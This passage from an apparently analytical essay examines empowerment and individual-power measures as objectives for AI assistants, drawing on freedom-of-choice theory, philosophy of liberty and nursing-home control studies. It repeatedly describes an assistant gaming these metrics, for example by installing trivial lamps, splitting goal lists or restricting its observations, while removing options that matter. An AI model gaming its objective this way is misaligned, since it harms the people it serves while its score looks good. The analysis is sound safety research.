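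Myers and colleagues tested the method only with simulated people. In the grid with blocks, it matched Du and colleagues' assistant with two blocks and did much better with five or more. They also tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average game rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
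|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The simulated cook could affect the kitchen in trivial ways, such as by leaving an onion on one counter instead of another, and the assistant still helped, which is mildly encouraging. However, the cook had learned from people who were trying to make soup, so it influenced the kitchen mostly by cooking. It had little reason to move onions around for any other purpose, and the assistant could not add anything new to the kitchen.

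In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another onion there, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues present this as cooperation, because the assistant followed the person's lead and gave the person's action more impact. Someone who wanted soup quickly might have preferred help with the fuller pot.

The variance proxy did far worse than random behavior in two of the three kitchens. Myers and colleagues say it did poorly because empowerment is hard to estimate from random trajectories in complex environments. An assistant that kept the cooks' options open without helping to make soup would also score badly, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the game rewards alone.

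Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can restrict what it observes might raise the score without helping anyone, because the measure assumes that the person and the assistant share the same view of the world. They mention this as a limitation and didn't test it. The problem resembles that of learned summaries that drop whatever the person can't control reliably.

### Is a variable name a decision?

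The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues works in the richest environment of the three, and the one with the most trivial effects.

| Experiment | What the measure registers | Trivial effects within the person's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with blocks | Where the person and the blocks end up | None |
| Lunar Lander | How widely the lander's final positions spread | Positions in mid-air |
| Overcooked | The state of the kitchen under actual play | Where to leave an onion, for example |
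| Code completion | Which text comes next | Names, comments and spacing |

The method starts with finished programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then reads on from the cut and calculates how probable the following text was. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which

−log₂ p(text) < η

where p(text) is the probability of the whole stretch and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. Probabilities multiply from word to word, so the bits of surprise add up. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The first three together have a probability of about 0.85, which is 0.24 bits, and the fourth brings the total to 0.39 bits. With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

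Ellis and colleagues used that threshold, which requires a probability of at least 80%, in simulations. For the study with real programmers, they used a threshold of 4 bits, chosen after a pilot study. That threshold requires a probability of only about 6%, so an assistant trained with it can write through three choices, each as uncertain as a coin toss, without stopping.

The connection to empowerment is an upper limit. A programmer's next word can't tell us more about the future text than the uncertainty in the word itself:

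I(next word; future text) ≤ H(next word)

An easily predicted word therefore has little influence, but an unpredictable word may also have little, because it may affect nothing else. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of the uncertainty rough, since it relies on a single example and on a language model's prediction of what a programmer would write.

Suppose a programmer needs a name for a running total, and eight names are equally likely, so the choice has 3 bits of uncertainty. The name recurs throughout the program, so the later text reveals which one the programmer picked. The measure therefore counts nearly all 3 bits as influence, even though the program would produce the same output with any of the eight names, as long as the programmer used it consistently.

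Suppose a loop stops just before the last item on a list or just after it, depending on whether the programmer writes "<" or "<=". The model gives "<" a probability of 95%. This choice has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, less than a tenth as much as the name, yet it decides whether the program works. With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant would leave the name to the programmer but could fill in the "<" itself.

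Some names matter. A name may help a colleague understand the code a year later, and renaming a function can break other programs that call it. Even in a private script, a programmer may care about names for their own sake. A name's unpredictability doesn't distinguish these cases from a throwaway loop counter.

The model that estimates the probabilities also has no access to the problem the programmer is trying to solve. If the problem says to divide by 998,244,353, the model may assign that number a very low probability, even though the programmer has no choice about it. The assistant would then stop there as if the programmer had a decision to make.

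These mistakes usually do little harm. A programmer who has to type a name loses a few seconds, and can reject a wrong comparison if they notice it. The assistant seems to be useful overall. In simulations on 554 programming problems, with another language model acting as the programmer, a small model trained this way more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

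People in the study may have liked getting fewer and shorter interruptions, rather than having the important decisions left to them. The trained assistant's suggestions averaged 44 characters, compared with 82 for the other model, and it made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. A comparison with an assistant that stopped equally early, but at random points, could separate these explanations. In the simulations, the empowerment method solved more problems than assistants trained to stop after a fixed or random number of words. This is some evidence that the stopping points matter, at least for a simulated programmer.

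Training also could not have taught this assistant to create pointless choices. It learned by imitating a fixed collection of programs, which a language model had written in advance, up to the chosen stopping points, and it was never rewarded for the number of choices it left open. An assistant trained by trial and error to leave the programmer as many unpredictable choices as possible would have an incentive to create pointless ones. It could split one calculation into ten named steps, which would give the programmer ten names to choose but no more control over what the program does.

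## When is control trivial, and who decides?

Most people would call naming ten needless steps a trivial choice, but the formula for empowerment doesn't distinguish trivial choices from important ones. Economists and philosophers ran into the same problem decades ago when they tried to measure a person's freedom by counting options.

### Three axioms that force counting

Economists call the options a person could choose from an "opportunity set". Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, describes the usual method, which is to take a finite list of possible options, rank sets of them by the freedom they offer, and state axioms that a sensible ranking should satisfy. Sometimes only one ranking satisfies the axioms.

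Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

1. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom. Someone who can only go to the clinic has no choice, and neither does someone who can only stay at home.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

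Each axiom sounds harmless, but together they imply that a choice between visiting a clinic and calling a daughter offers exactly as much freedom as a choice between turning a lamp red and turning it blue. By the first axiom, "clinic" alone ties with "red" alone. By the third, they still tie when "call" is added to both, so {clinic, call} ties with {red, call}. The first axiom also makes "call" tie with "blue", and adding "red" to both makes {red, call} tie with {red, blue}. Therefore {clinic, call} ties with {red, blue}.

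Swapping options one at a time in the same way shows that any two sets of equal size tie. Under the second axiom, two options rank above one, and adding options to both sides extends this to three against two, and so on. The sets can therefore be ranked only by size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves describe this ranking as "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

In a world without chance, empowerment gives the same ranking, since it rises whenever the number of reachable states does. It also satisfies each axiom if we treat each reachable state as an option. One state always gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and adding a new state to each of two sets raises both counts by one, so the larger set stays larger. Unlike the theorem, empowerment also measures how much more freedom one set offers than another and covers unreliable actions.

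The second axiom lets trivial options in, because it makes any second option an improvement, even another lamp color. Under the first and third axioms, either every second option adds to freedom or none does, so replacing the second axiom with one that lets only some options add nothing would contradict the other two. Suppose that adding "blue" to "clinic" leaves a person no freer. "Blue" alone ties with "call" alone, so {clinic, blue} ties with {clinic, call}, and adding the call to the daughter doesn't make the person freer either.

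Anyone who wants to discount the lamp must therefore also give up one of the other axioms. The third is already suspect for another reason. A person who can travel only by bus ties with one who can travel only by red taxi. If both gain a blue taxi, they still tie under this axiom, even though the first can now choose between a bus and a taxi, while the second can choose only between taxis of different colors.

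Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule for such cases that groups similar options and counts the groups. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, derives that rule from the first axiom and two conditions about similarity. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares simple counting with rules based on the range that the options span. Either approach would give a low score to a motor that can hang a picture at 1,024 heights within a millimeter, since the heights are all alike and span almost no range. But the grouping rule still counts a group of trivial options as much as a group of important ones, so an assistant could inflate the count by installing a lamp, a fan and a doorbell chime instead of three lamps.

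### Traffic lights in London

The dispute among philosophers began with the idea of negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in someone's way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* opens with a driver who turns left at one junction and right at the next. Nobody forces or prevents either turn, so the driver is free in the negative sense, whatever the reasons for the journey.

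If freedom is the absence of obstacles, it seems we could compare two countries by counting obstacles. Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's wrong with negative liberty*, tried this on Britain and Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Albania had few traffic lights, while London had many. Most Londoners didn't worship in public, and those who did went about once a week, but nearly everyone had to stop at lights every day. Suppose a Londoner meets ten red lights a day and an Albanian believer misses one service a week. The lights block seventy acts a week and the ban blocks one, so on a simple count Albania is the freer country.

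Taylor meant this as a refutation. He argues that nobody accepts the result because religion is central to how believers understand their lives, while waiting at a junction is a nuisance that hardly counts as a loss of freedom. He concludes that we can't say how free people are without judging how significant the blocked actions are to human purposes. If he is right, refining a count of lamp patterns wouldn't make it a measure of the man's freedom, because the count omits this significance, which is what makes freedom worth measuring.

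If significance counts, someone has to judge it, and Taylor denies that the person concerned always judges correctly. A fear of public speaking may keep people from a career they would find fulfilling, and they may misjudge which of their own desires matter. An assistant that adopted this view could overrule people's accounts of their own goals, which is one of the dangers that led researchers to empowerment.

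### Counting without judging

Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends measuring freedom without judging which options are significant. One of his arguments is that if only significant options counted, calling someone freer would only mean that they can do more of what is worth doing, and the word "freedom" would add nothing. Carter thinks freedom has value beyond the particular things it lets people do, because people don't know what they will want later or what they have yet to discover. Supporters of empowerment give much the same reason for leaving goals out of their measure.

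Carter also objects that counting "one service" against "seventy stops" depends on how one describes the actions. He would instead measure their physical extent, by dividing space and time into equal small units and counting the combinations of movements open to a person. A red light blocks one direction of travel for half a minute, while a ban on religion blocks journeys, gatherings, ceremonies and hours of reading. A believer who defies the ban may also go to prison and lose almost every other movement. By this measure, Albania could rank as less free without anyone having to judge the value of religion.

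Counting only the man's own movements works well in the house where the assistant installs ten lamps and locks the front door. The switches add almost nothing, since he could already press his finger against the same places on the wall, and the lock removes every movement he could have made outside. But swallowing his medicine then counts the same as swallowing a peppermint. If the assistant swapped the two, the measure would not fall until his health failed.

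Counting the effects of his movements restores the medicine's score, at least over a long horizon, because staying alive makes so many later movements possible. It also restores the score of the lamps, which can light rooms in 1,024 combinations. The call to his daughter scores little on either version, since it takes a few movements of the hand and mouth. Carter's reply does weaken Taylor's example, but in the house it keeps the front door's score high because streets are large, not because one leads to the clinic.

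Physical extent may also fail to account for variety. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique, notes that both camps want more varied options to count as more freedom. But variety seems to depend on which differences are significant, which is a value judgment. Carter claims that his theory matches the usual verdicts about variety without making any such judgment.

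Carter's strongest argument, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, is that if overall freedom depends on values, it becomes very hard to say which of two people has more of it. An assistant serving a couple would face this problem daily. If she cares about the garden and he cares about the telephone, there may be no common scale for comparing an hour spent on each. Bits provide one, but only by ignoring how much the garden and the telephone matter to anyone.

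The two debates also differ in purpose. Carter wanted to compare existing societies, and no government was removing traffic lights to improve its score. An assistant that maximizes a count will look for whatever the count overvalues, so a measure good enough for political philosophy could still be a bad objective for an assistant.

### Counting attributes instead of options

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, give up equal counting altogether. Their main application is biodiversity, where one could ask which species Noah should take on the ark. Each species has attributes, such as being a mammal, and each attribute has a value. The diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one member has:

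v(S) = Σ λ(a), over every attribute a that some member of S has

Here λ(a) is the weight of attribute a. The mammal weight counts only once, so a second mammal adds only the weights of its new attributes.

The same formula can score a person's options. Suppose medical care has a weight of 6, getting out of the house 3, exercise 2, and changing the light 1. Each lamp pattern has a further weight of 0.1 because it differs from the others. A trip to the clinic gives the man medical care and gets him out of the house. A walk in the park gives him exercise and also gets him out.

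| Options | Number of options | Attributes on offer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| Clinic, walk | 2 | 6 + 3 + 2 | 11 |
| Clinic, one lamp pattern | 2 | 6 + 3 + 1 + 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Two lamp patterns | 2 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 lamp patterns | 1,024 | 1 + 102.4 | 103.4 |

The three sets of two options, which tie under simple counting, now get very different scores. But the last row shows that small weights don't stop padding. Even at a tenth of a point per pattern, the lamps score far higher than the clinic, because the assistant can supply so many patterns. Preventing this would require a weight of zero for each pattern, and then all 1,024 together would be worth 1. Simple counting is the special case in which each option has one attribute, its own identity, and all the weights are equal.

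The first row poses a different problem, because a man whose only option is the clinic scores 9, while a man who can choose between two lamp patterns scores 1.2. This violates the first of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, and it looks wrong as a measure of freedom, since the first man has no choice. The formula measures the value of what is on offer, so an assistant could score well by offering one excellent option and refusing everything else.

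Someone has to choose the attributes and decide how much each is worth, or value whole sets of options and work backwards to the weights, because the formula doesn't supply them. For example, adding the weights of the walk's attributes gives it a value of 3 + 2 = 5. Working backwards, someone who valued the clinic at 9, the walk at 5 and the two together at 11 could calculate that the options share attributes worth 9 + 5 − 11 = 3, which is the weight for getting out of the house. The arithmetic makes these judgments explicit and checks that they are consistent. The choice of attributes also depends on what the measure is for. Matthias Ammann and colleagues use the same model to measure how diverse a set of preferences is, and one of their possible attributes is ranking a certain alternative first.

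In a nursing home, the staff might well give watering a houseplant a weight close to zero.

### A plant to look after

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, tested whether making small decisions could help nursing-home residents. They suspected that some of the residents' decline came from living where they had almost nothing to decide. They ran the experiment in Hamden, Connecticut, on two floors with similar residents, and randomly assigned a treatment to each floor.

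The home's administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide how to arrange their furniture, for example, and each could choose a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. They also received plants, but the nurses watered them.

Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being than those on the second. Happiness scores rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, according to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness. These scores come from 45 people, because about half of the residents gave no usable answers.

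Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months and found that nurses still rated the fourth floor more favorably. They also reported that 7 of its 47 residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of 44 on the other floor (30%). The difference in deaths made the study famous, but its test statistic was wrong. The correction, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, lowered it from 3.14 to 1.73, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the treatment made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to McKnight's in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*.

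Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no true effect on mortality, since a study this small could easily miss one. His objection to the design is more serious. Langer and Rodin assigned floors rather than individuals, so any other difference between the floors, such as kinder nurses or more sunlight, could explain the result. With only one floor in each group, even the corrected figure overstates the evidence. The fourth floor was also slightly happier to begin with. Its residents received a speech, some choices and a plant all at once, so nobody can tell which of these helped, or whether the plant helped by giving them control or just by getting them out of their chairs.

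Later work offers partial support. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that people with a stronger sense of control were less likely to die. But illness can also reduce a person's sense of control, and adjusting for other factors may not remove that effect. *The effects of a control-enhancing intervention for nursing home residents* randomized residents individually, offering ten a plant and giving ten the usual care. How much they benefited depended on their cognitive functioning and on how far they saw events as under their own control. A study of twenty people can't settle much, but the plant probably didn't mean the same thing to all of them.

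### When the visits stopped

Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment in the 1970s with student visitors. Some nursing-home residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed. A second group had no say but knew the times in advance, a third received visits at unpredictable times, and a fourth received none. The residents who controlled the visits did better than those in the last two groups, but so did those who knew when to expect them.

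The first two groups differed greatly in empowerment. A resident who could choose among eight visiting times had 3 bits of control over them, and one who only had the timetable had 0. If both groups benefited about equally, some of the apparent value of control may come from knowing what will happen.

In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, Schulz and Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended and found that the benefits had disappeared. The residents who had gained most from the visits declined sharply after the study ended, while the other groups showed no comparable drop. Each group had only about ten people, so the finding is fragile, but it suggests that giving people a small amount of control and then withdrawing it can leave them worse off than never giving it.

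Empowerment can't measure that harm. If an assistant gives someone 3 bits of control over a visitor's timetable and removes it two months later, the score rises by 3 bits and then returns to where it began. An assistant that kept replacing one small control with another could hold the score steady while the person went through one loss after another.

### Trivial for whom?

The size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it is trivial. *Flipping Patients and Frames*, an article on patients in medicine, retells an extreme case from Primo Levi's account of Auschwitz. An older prisoner urged Levi to keep washing himself, and Levi thought this absurd because the water was filthy and washing used up strength he needed to survive. He later understood that the purpose of washing was to preserve his dignity. Someone who considered only physical results would have left washing off a list of his useful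 actions, as Levi did at first.

By a better test, two outcomes differ trivially for a person if they are equally good for every goal the person might hold, both now and later. The test has to include the future because two outcomes can look equally good today even though one would prevent the person from getting something they will want next year.

By this test, triviality is a property of differences between outcomes, not of devices. The ten lamps in the man's house can be set in 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits. If he cares only whether the lamp by his chair is on, so that he can read, the patterns fall into two groups and 1 of the 10 bits is useful. If he also needs the hall lamp at night to avoid a fall, there are four groups and 2 useful bits. If he also leaves a lamp in the window each evening to tell a neighbor that he is well, there are eight groups and 3 useful bits. The wiring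 and his empowerment are the same in all three cases.

An outsider's list of trivial things can therefore include things that matter to a person and omit things that don't. A designer who listed lamps as trivial would let the assistant disable the one in the window, and a designer who left "social contact" off the list might protect a weekly sing-along that the man dreads. Lists written for a typical person will fail most often for people with unusual goals, who may also have the hardest time getting anyone to correct the list.

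Asking the person is the natural alternative, and the man could explain the lamp in his window in one sentence. But people can't list every goal in advance, and someone who has spent years with nothing to decide may have stopped wanting things they would value again if given the chance. Langer and Rodin hypothesized that this kind of damage is partly reversible. If they were right, a second-floor resident asked to list what mattered would have left things out, and an assistant that relied on the list would have had no reason to offer a plant.

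## Does counting attainable goals instead of effects solve the problem?

Counting attainable goals solves the problem only if someone supplies a good list of goals. A goal-based measure gives the right result in the hall with the seven switches, where empowerment fails. But anyone who can add trivial goals to the list can inflate this measure as easily as an assistant with a box of lamps can inflate empowerment.

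### Merging states that differ only in trivial ways

A simpler fix is to keep empowerment but count two outcomes as one when the difference between them is trivial for the person. The 1,024 lamp patterns in the man's house then count as one, and his empowerment depends only on the clinic, the medicine and the call to his daughter.

Let f(S) be the group that contains state S. The information that his actions carry about the exact state splits into two parts:

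I(A;S) = I(A;f(S)) + I(A;S|f(S))

The last term is the information the actions still give about the exact state once we know its group. It can't be negative, so merging can't raise the score. *Prediction and Empowerment* also proves that merging lowers capacity by at most the largest uncertainty about the exact state that could remain once we know the group. Ten lamps leave at most 10 bits of such uncertainty, so merging their patterns removes at most 10 bits.

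In a world without chance, the merged score is the logarithm of the number of groups the person can reach. The table gives the scores for the house with ten lamps under five merging rules.

| States that the rule treats as the same | Door open (bits) | Door locked (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 12 |
| Those that differ only in the lamps | 3 | 2 |
| Those that differ only in lamps other than the one in the window | 4 | 3 |
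| Those that differ only in the lamps or the call | 2 | 1 |
| Those that differ only in the clinic, the medicine or the call | 10 | 10 |

The second rule gives exactly the man's consequential control. If he needs the lamp in the window to signal his neighbor, the third rule is right instead. Under the fourth rule, the assistant could cut off the telephone without lowering the score. A designer who records only the settings of household devices would end up with the last rule, absurd as it looks, and locking the front door would then not lower the score.

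A merging rule also has to handle devices that don't exist yet. Suppose the rule covers lamps and the assistant installs fans. If the measure counts unfamiliar devices by default, the fans inflate the score. If it merges them by default, it gives no protection to a new device that matters, such as a screen that lets the man see his grandchildren.

Designers could avoid writing a rule for each device by starting from a list of goals and merging any two states that satisfy exactly the same goals. Three yes-or-no goals would leave at most eight groups, however many lamps the house has. But with such a list, designers could also ask directly how likely the man is to attain each goal.

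### From capability to individual power

Heitzig and Potham build their measure on that question. They represent a goal as the set of states in which it counts as attained. The goal "be at the clinic" contains every state in which the man is there, whatever his lamps are doing. His capability for a goal g in state s is

- 1, if s already belongs to g
- 0, if s lies outside g and nothing more can happen
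- γ times the average capability in the next state, otherwise

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts delay. With γ = 0.95, his capability is 0.95 for a goal he would certainly attain in one step and 0.86 for one he would certainly attain in three. If he has an 80% chance of attaining the goal in one step and no chance afterwards, his capability is 0.76. The average uses a model of how he would behave if he had that goal. The assistant repeats the calculation for every goal on the list, without guessing which goal he actually has.

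Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham favor 2), makes reliable control count for more. Suppose a person chooses between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them, each a goal. Every capability is ½, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and their power is 0 bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. With ζ = 1, both people would have 1 bit.

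Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Coverage and neutrality are two of the three that matter most for trivial control. Coverage requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal. Under neutrality, power depends only on how large the capabilities are, not on which goals they belong to. If the man loses the ability to see a doctor and gains an equally reliable ability to turn a lamp red, and both are on the list, his power stays the same.

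Composition additivity covers a life that divides into independent parts. If one part offers goals such as "see the doctor", the other offers goals such as "have a red lamp", and the list contains every combination, the power from the two parts must add up. The logarithm achieves this. The chance of attaining two independent goals is the product of the separate chances, so

Σ Σ (C₁C₂)^ζ = (Σ C₁^ζ) × (Σ C₂^ζ)

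and the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms. Strictly, this works only without the discount. If both goals take one step, the combined goal also takes one step and loses a single factor of γ, while the product loses two. The discrepancy is small when γ is close to 1. Additivity is also what allowed ten lamps to add 10 bits to empowerment, and individual power keeps it.

### What the measure gets right

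In the hall, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list four goals, one for each room. With the switches on and the doors locked, every capability is 0. They leave out the discount, so with the doors unlocked every capability is 1, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that maximizes individual power therefore unlocks the doors.

The score with the switches on is log 0, which is minus infinity. This is possible because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the coverage axiom, which lets the hall belong to no goal. Adding a fifth goal, "stay in the hall", would restore coverage. The person would then have 0 bits with the switches on and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits with the doors unlocked, and the assistant would still make the right choice.

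The measure also discourages padding a single menu. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong option. With k options, each serving a different goal, the person picks the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With ζ = 2, power peaks at about e^β − 1 options. If β is 3, five options give 1.80 bits, nineteen give 2.40, and fifty give only 2.08. Empowerment, which assumes that people can find every option, would rise from 2.32 bits to 5.64 over the same range. An assistant that maximizes individual power therefore has a reason to keep a menu short enough to use.

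But this protection applies only to options competing within one choice. Ten lamps with separate switches present ten small choices. At the same error rate, each two-way switch contributes 0.86 bits if its settings count as goals, and because the measure is additive, the ten switches together contribute 8.6 bits.

The measure also gives important outcomes that depend on luck no more weight than empowerment does. The drug cures half of the patients who use it, and nobody recovers without it. If "recover" and "stay ill" are both on the list of goals, the capabilities are ½ and 1, and power is log₂ (¼ + 1) ≈ 0.32 bits, which happens to be exactly the drug's empowerment. A lamp that always responds to its switch still gets 1 bit if "on" and "off" are goals.

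### Splitting goals

The good result in the hall depends on how finely the list of goals divides the world. The coverage axiom requires some goal for a person who stays in the hall. The single goal "stay in the hall" satisfies it, but so do 128 goals, one for staying in the hall with each possible pattern of switches. With the switches connected, a person can reach 64 of these patterns in three steps, which gives 6 bits if we ignore the discount. With the doors unlocked and the switches disconnected, they can attain five goals (the four rooms, or the hall with every switch off), which gives only 2.32 bits, so the assistant locks the doors again.

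The same thing happens in the man's house. Eight coarse goals, one for each combination of clinic, medicine and call, give him 3 bits. Splitting each goal by the 1,024 lamp patterns makes 8,192 goals, which give him 13 bits.

| The house | Power with 8 coarse goals (bits) | Power with 8,192 fine goals (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No lamps, door open | 3 | 3 |
| Ten lamps, door open | 3 | 13 |
| Ten lamps, door locked | 2 | 12 |
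| Ten lamps, none of his three choices left | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the fine list treats a house without lamps as one in which every lamp is off. The right-hand column then matches his empowerment exactly. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, for a single choice, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if every final outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person never makes a mistake.

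Uneven splitting is worse, because real losses may then barely lower the man's measured power. Suppose the list splits only one of his eight futures, the one in which he stays at home, takes his medicine and calls his daughter. It then has 1,024 + 7 = 1,031 goals, and he has 10.01 bits. The assistant could take away the other seven futures, including every visit to the clinic, and lower his measured power by only 0.01 bits. This can happen unintentionally if the list describes evenings at home in more detail than anything else.

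Goals can also overlap, which creates a form of inflation that empowerment doesn't have. Someone locked in a room with a bright lamp they can't turn off has an empowerment of 0. But if the list contains 1,024 goals of the form "the room is brighter than this level", and all of them are met, every capability is 1 and the person has 10 bits of individual power without being able to change anything. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoided this by requiring every course of events to fulfil exactly one goal. The 2026 version requires only that the goals cover every course of events. Restoring the older condition would stop the double counting in the locked room, but it wouldn't stop splitting, because the man's 8,192 fine goals don't overlap.

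Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, so they don't want an assistant to maximize it fully. Their assistant instead chooses at random, with the probability of each option proportional to 2 raised to the power of β times its score. A higher value of β, which here is the assistant's own parameter, brings it closer to full maximization. Choosing this way helps with small errors in the score. But suppose the assistant can either leave the house alone or install the lamps and lock the door, and the second option scores 9 bits more on the fine list. In the simplest case, with one person, one moment left to plan for and β at 1, the assistant is 2⁹ = 512 times as likely to choose the second option.

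### How aversion to inequality can hide a loss

When an assistant serves several people, Heitzig and Potham combine their individual powers into an aggregate that gives more weight to those who have less:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over the people, and the parameter ξ sets how strong the aversion to inequality is. With one person, P is ξ times their power. With more people, someone with very high power contributes almost nothing to the sum, so changes in their power hardly affect the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham intend this because they want the assistant to concentrate on people with little power.

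Suppose the man shares the house with his sister, each has 3 bits, and ξ is 1. The aggregate is −log₂ (⅛ + ⅛) = 2 bits. If the assistant takes one bit from the man, the aggregate falls to −log₂ (¼ + ⅛) ≈ 1.415, a drop of 0.585 bits. No finite gain for his sister could make up for this, since the aggregate would return to 2 only if her power were infinite.

Suppose lamps have first raised his score to 13 bits, while his sister still has 3. Taking one bit from him lowers the aggregate from about 2.9986 to 2.9972, a drop of 0.0014 bits. As before, the lost bit could be his access to the clinic, but a gain of about 0.0014 bits for his sister would now be enough to justify taking it. Because the lamps make him look powerful, the inequality-averse aggregate gives his losses very little weight.

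Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that ξ be greater than 0. In their 2025 version, they recommend at least 1, to protect the last bit of a person's power. The 2026 paper gives the exact guarantee that no gains for k others who start at 1 bit can justify cutting one person from 1 bit to 0, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This covers trades against one other person when ξ = 1 and up to three when ξ = 2.

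| ξ | Drop in the aggregate if the man starts at 3 bits | Drop if lamps have raised him to 13 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 1.322 | 0.000004 |

Raising ξ therefore doesn't help, because although it protects the man better when the scores are accurate, it hides his loss more completely when they are inflated. The formula that combines power over time has the same form, so a loss at a moment when inflated scores are high can also be hidden among the other moments.

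### Rewarding effects that reflect goals

Goal revelation, the information that events carry about the person's goal, seems to offer another solution. The switches add nothing to it when the person keeps trying a locked door, and splitting the world more finely doesn't raise it unless people's goals also become finer. An assistant might then reward only the effects of a person's actions that reflect their goals.

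Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that counting attainable goals instead of effects isn't enough. Their result concerns a scrambled interface, which responds to someone pursuing one goal as it would have responded to someone pursuing another, while the person acts exactly as before. On the panel whose two buttons each work nine times in ten, scrambling swaps the doors, so each button usually opens the door meant for the other.

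| Panel | Goal revelation (bits) | Capability for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Each button opens its own door nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Each button opens the other door nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0 |

Swapping the doors doesn't change how likely each result is overall, or how uncertain the result is once the goal is known. An observer can work out what the person wanted just as easily as before, by assuming it was the opposite of the result, but the person never gets it.

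The proof extends this to any number of goals. Shuffling the results among the goals leaves the same collection of possible behaviors, and mutual information depends only on that collection. If pursuing one goal never attained another by accident before the shuffle, every goal whose result moved now has a capability of 0. So a score that doesn't depend on which result goes with which goal can't guarantee that people get what they want. Ordinary empowerment is such a score, even when states are merged.

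The swap does change individual power. This measure treats all capabilities alike, but only after comparing each goal with the result of pursuing it.

The proposition assumes that people don't adapt. If they could press a panel many times, most would notice the swap and reverse their choices, as Reddy and colleagues' participants did when the cursor moved opposite to the mouse. But people can't adapt this way when they make a choice only once and can't undo it, such as signing an irreversible contract.

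*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) reports a related problem with a real robot that had to identify a person's recipe while helping with it. One method chose actions that narrowed down the possible recipes as quickly as possible, whether or not it was settling on the right one. The robot fetched an unneeded onion and took seven extra steps. This was a proof-of-concept trial with one of the researchers as the human partner. The robot was also gathering information through its own actions instead of improving the person's controls, but the failure is similar because certainty about a goal was rewarded separately from progress towards it.

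### Who writes the list of goals?

Capability keeps the link between a goal and its result, so the remaining weakness is the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham expect designers to derive it from large language models, which learn from what people write about wanting. This would need no data about the particular person and would reduce the harm from a wrong guess about an individual. But text describes some parts of life in more detail than others. A model could easily list a thousand colors for a kitchen and only a few ways to stay in touch with a daughter, and under neutrality, every color would count as a separate goal.

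Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger in an appendix. They note that a separate list of goals is open to distortion and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. Their alternative removes the list and makes every possible state a goal, or every possible continuation of events where different paths can lead to the same state. Power then follows from the model of the world, through a formula that works backwards from the end:

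2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability of reaching the next state s′ when the person tries to reach it. If there is no chance or discounting, the formula counts the present state and every continuation from it.

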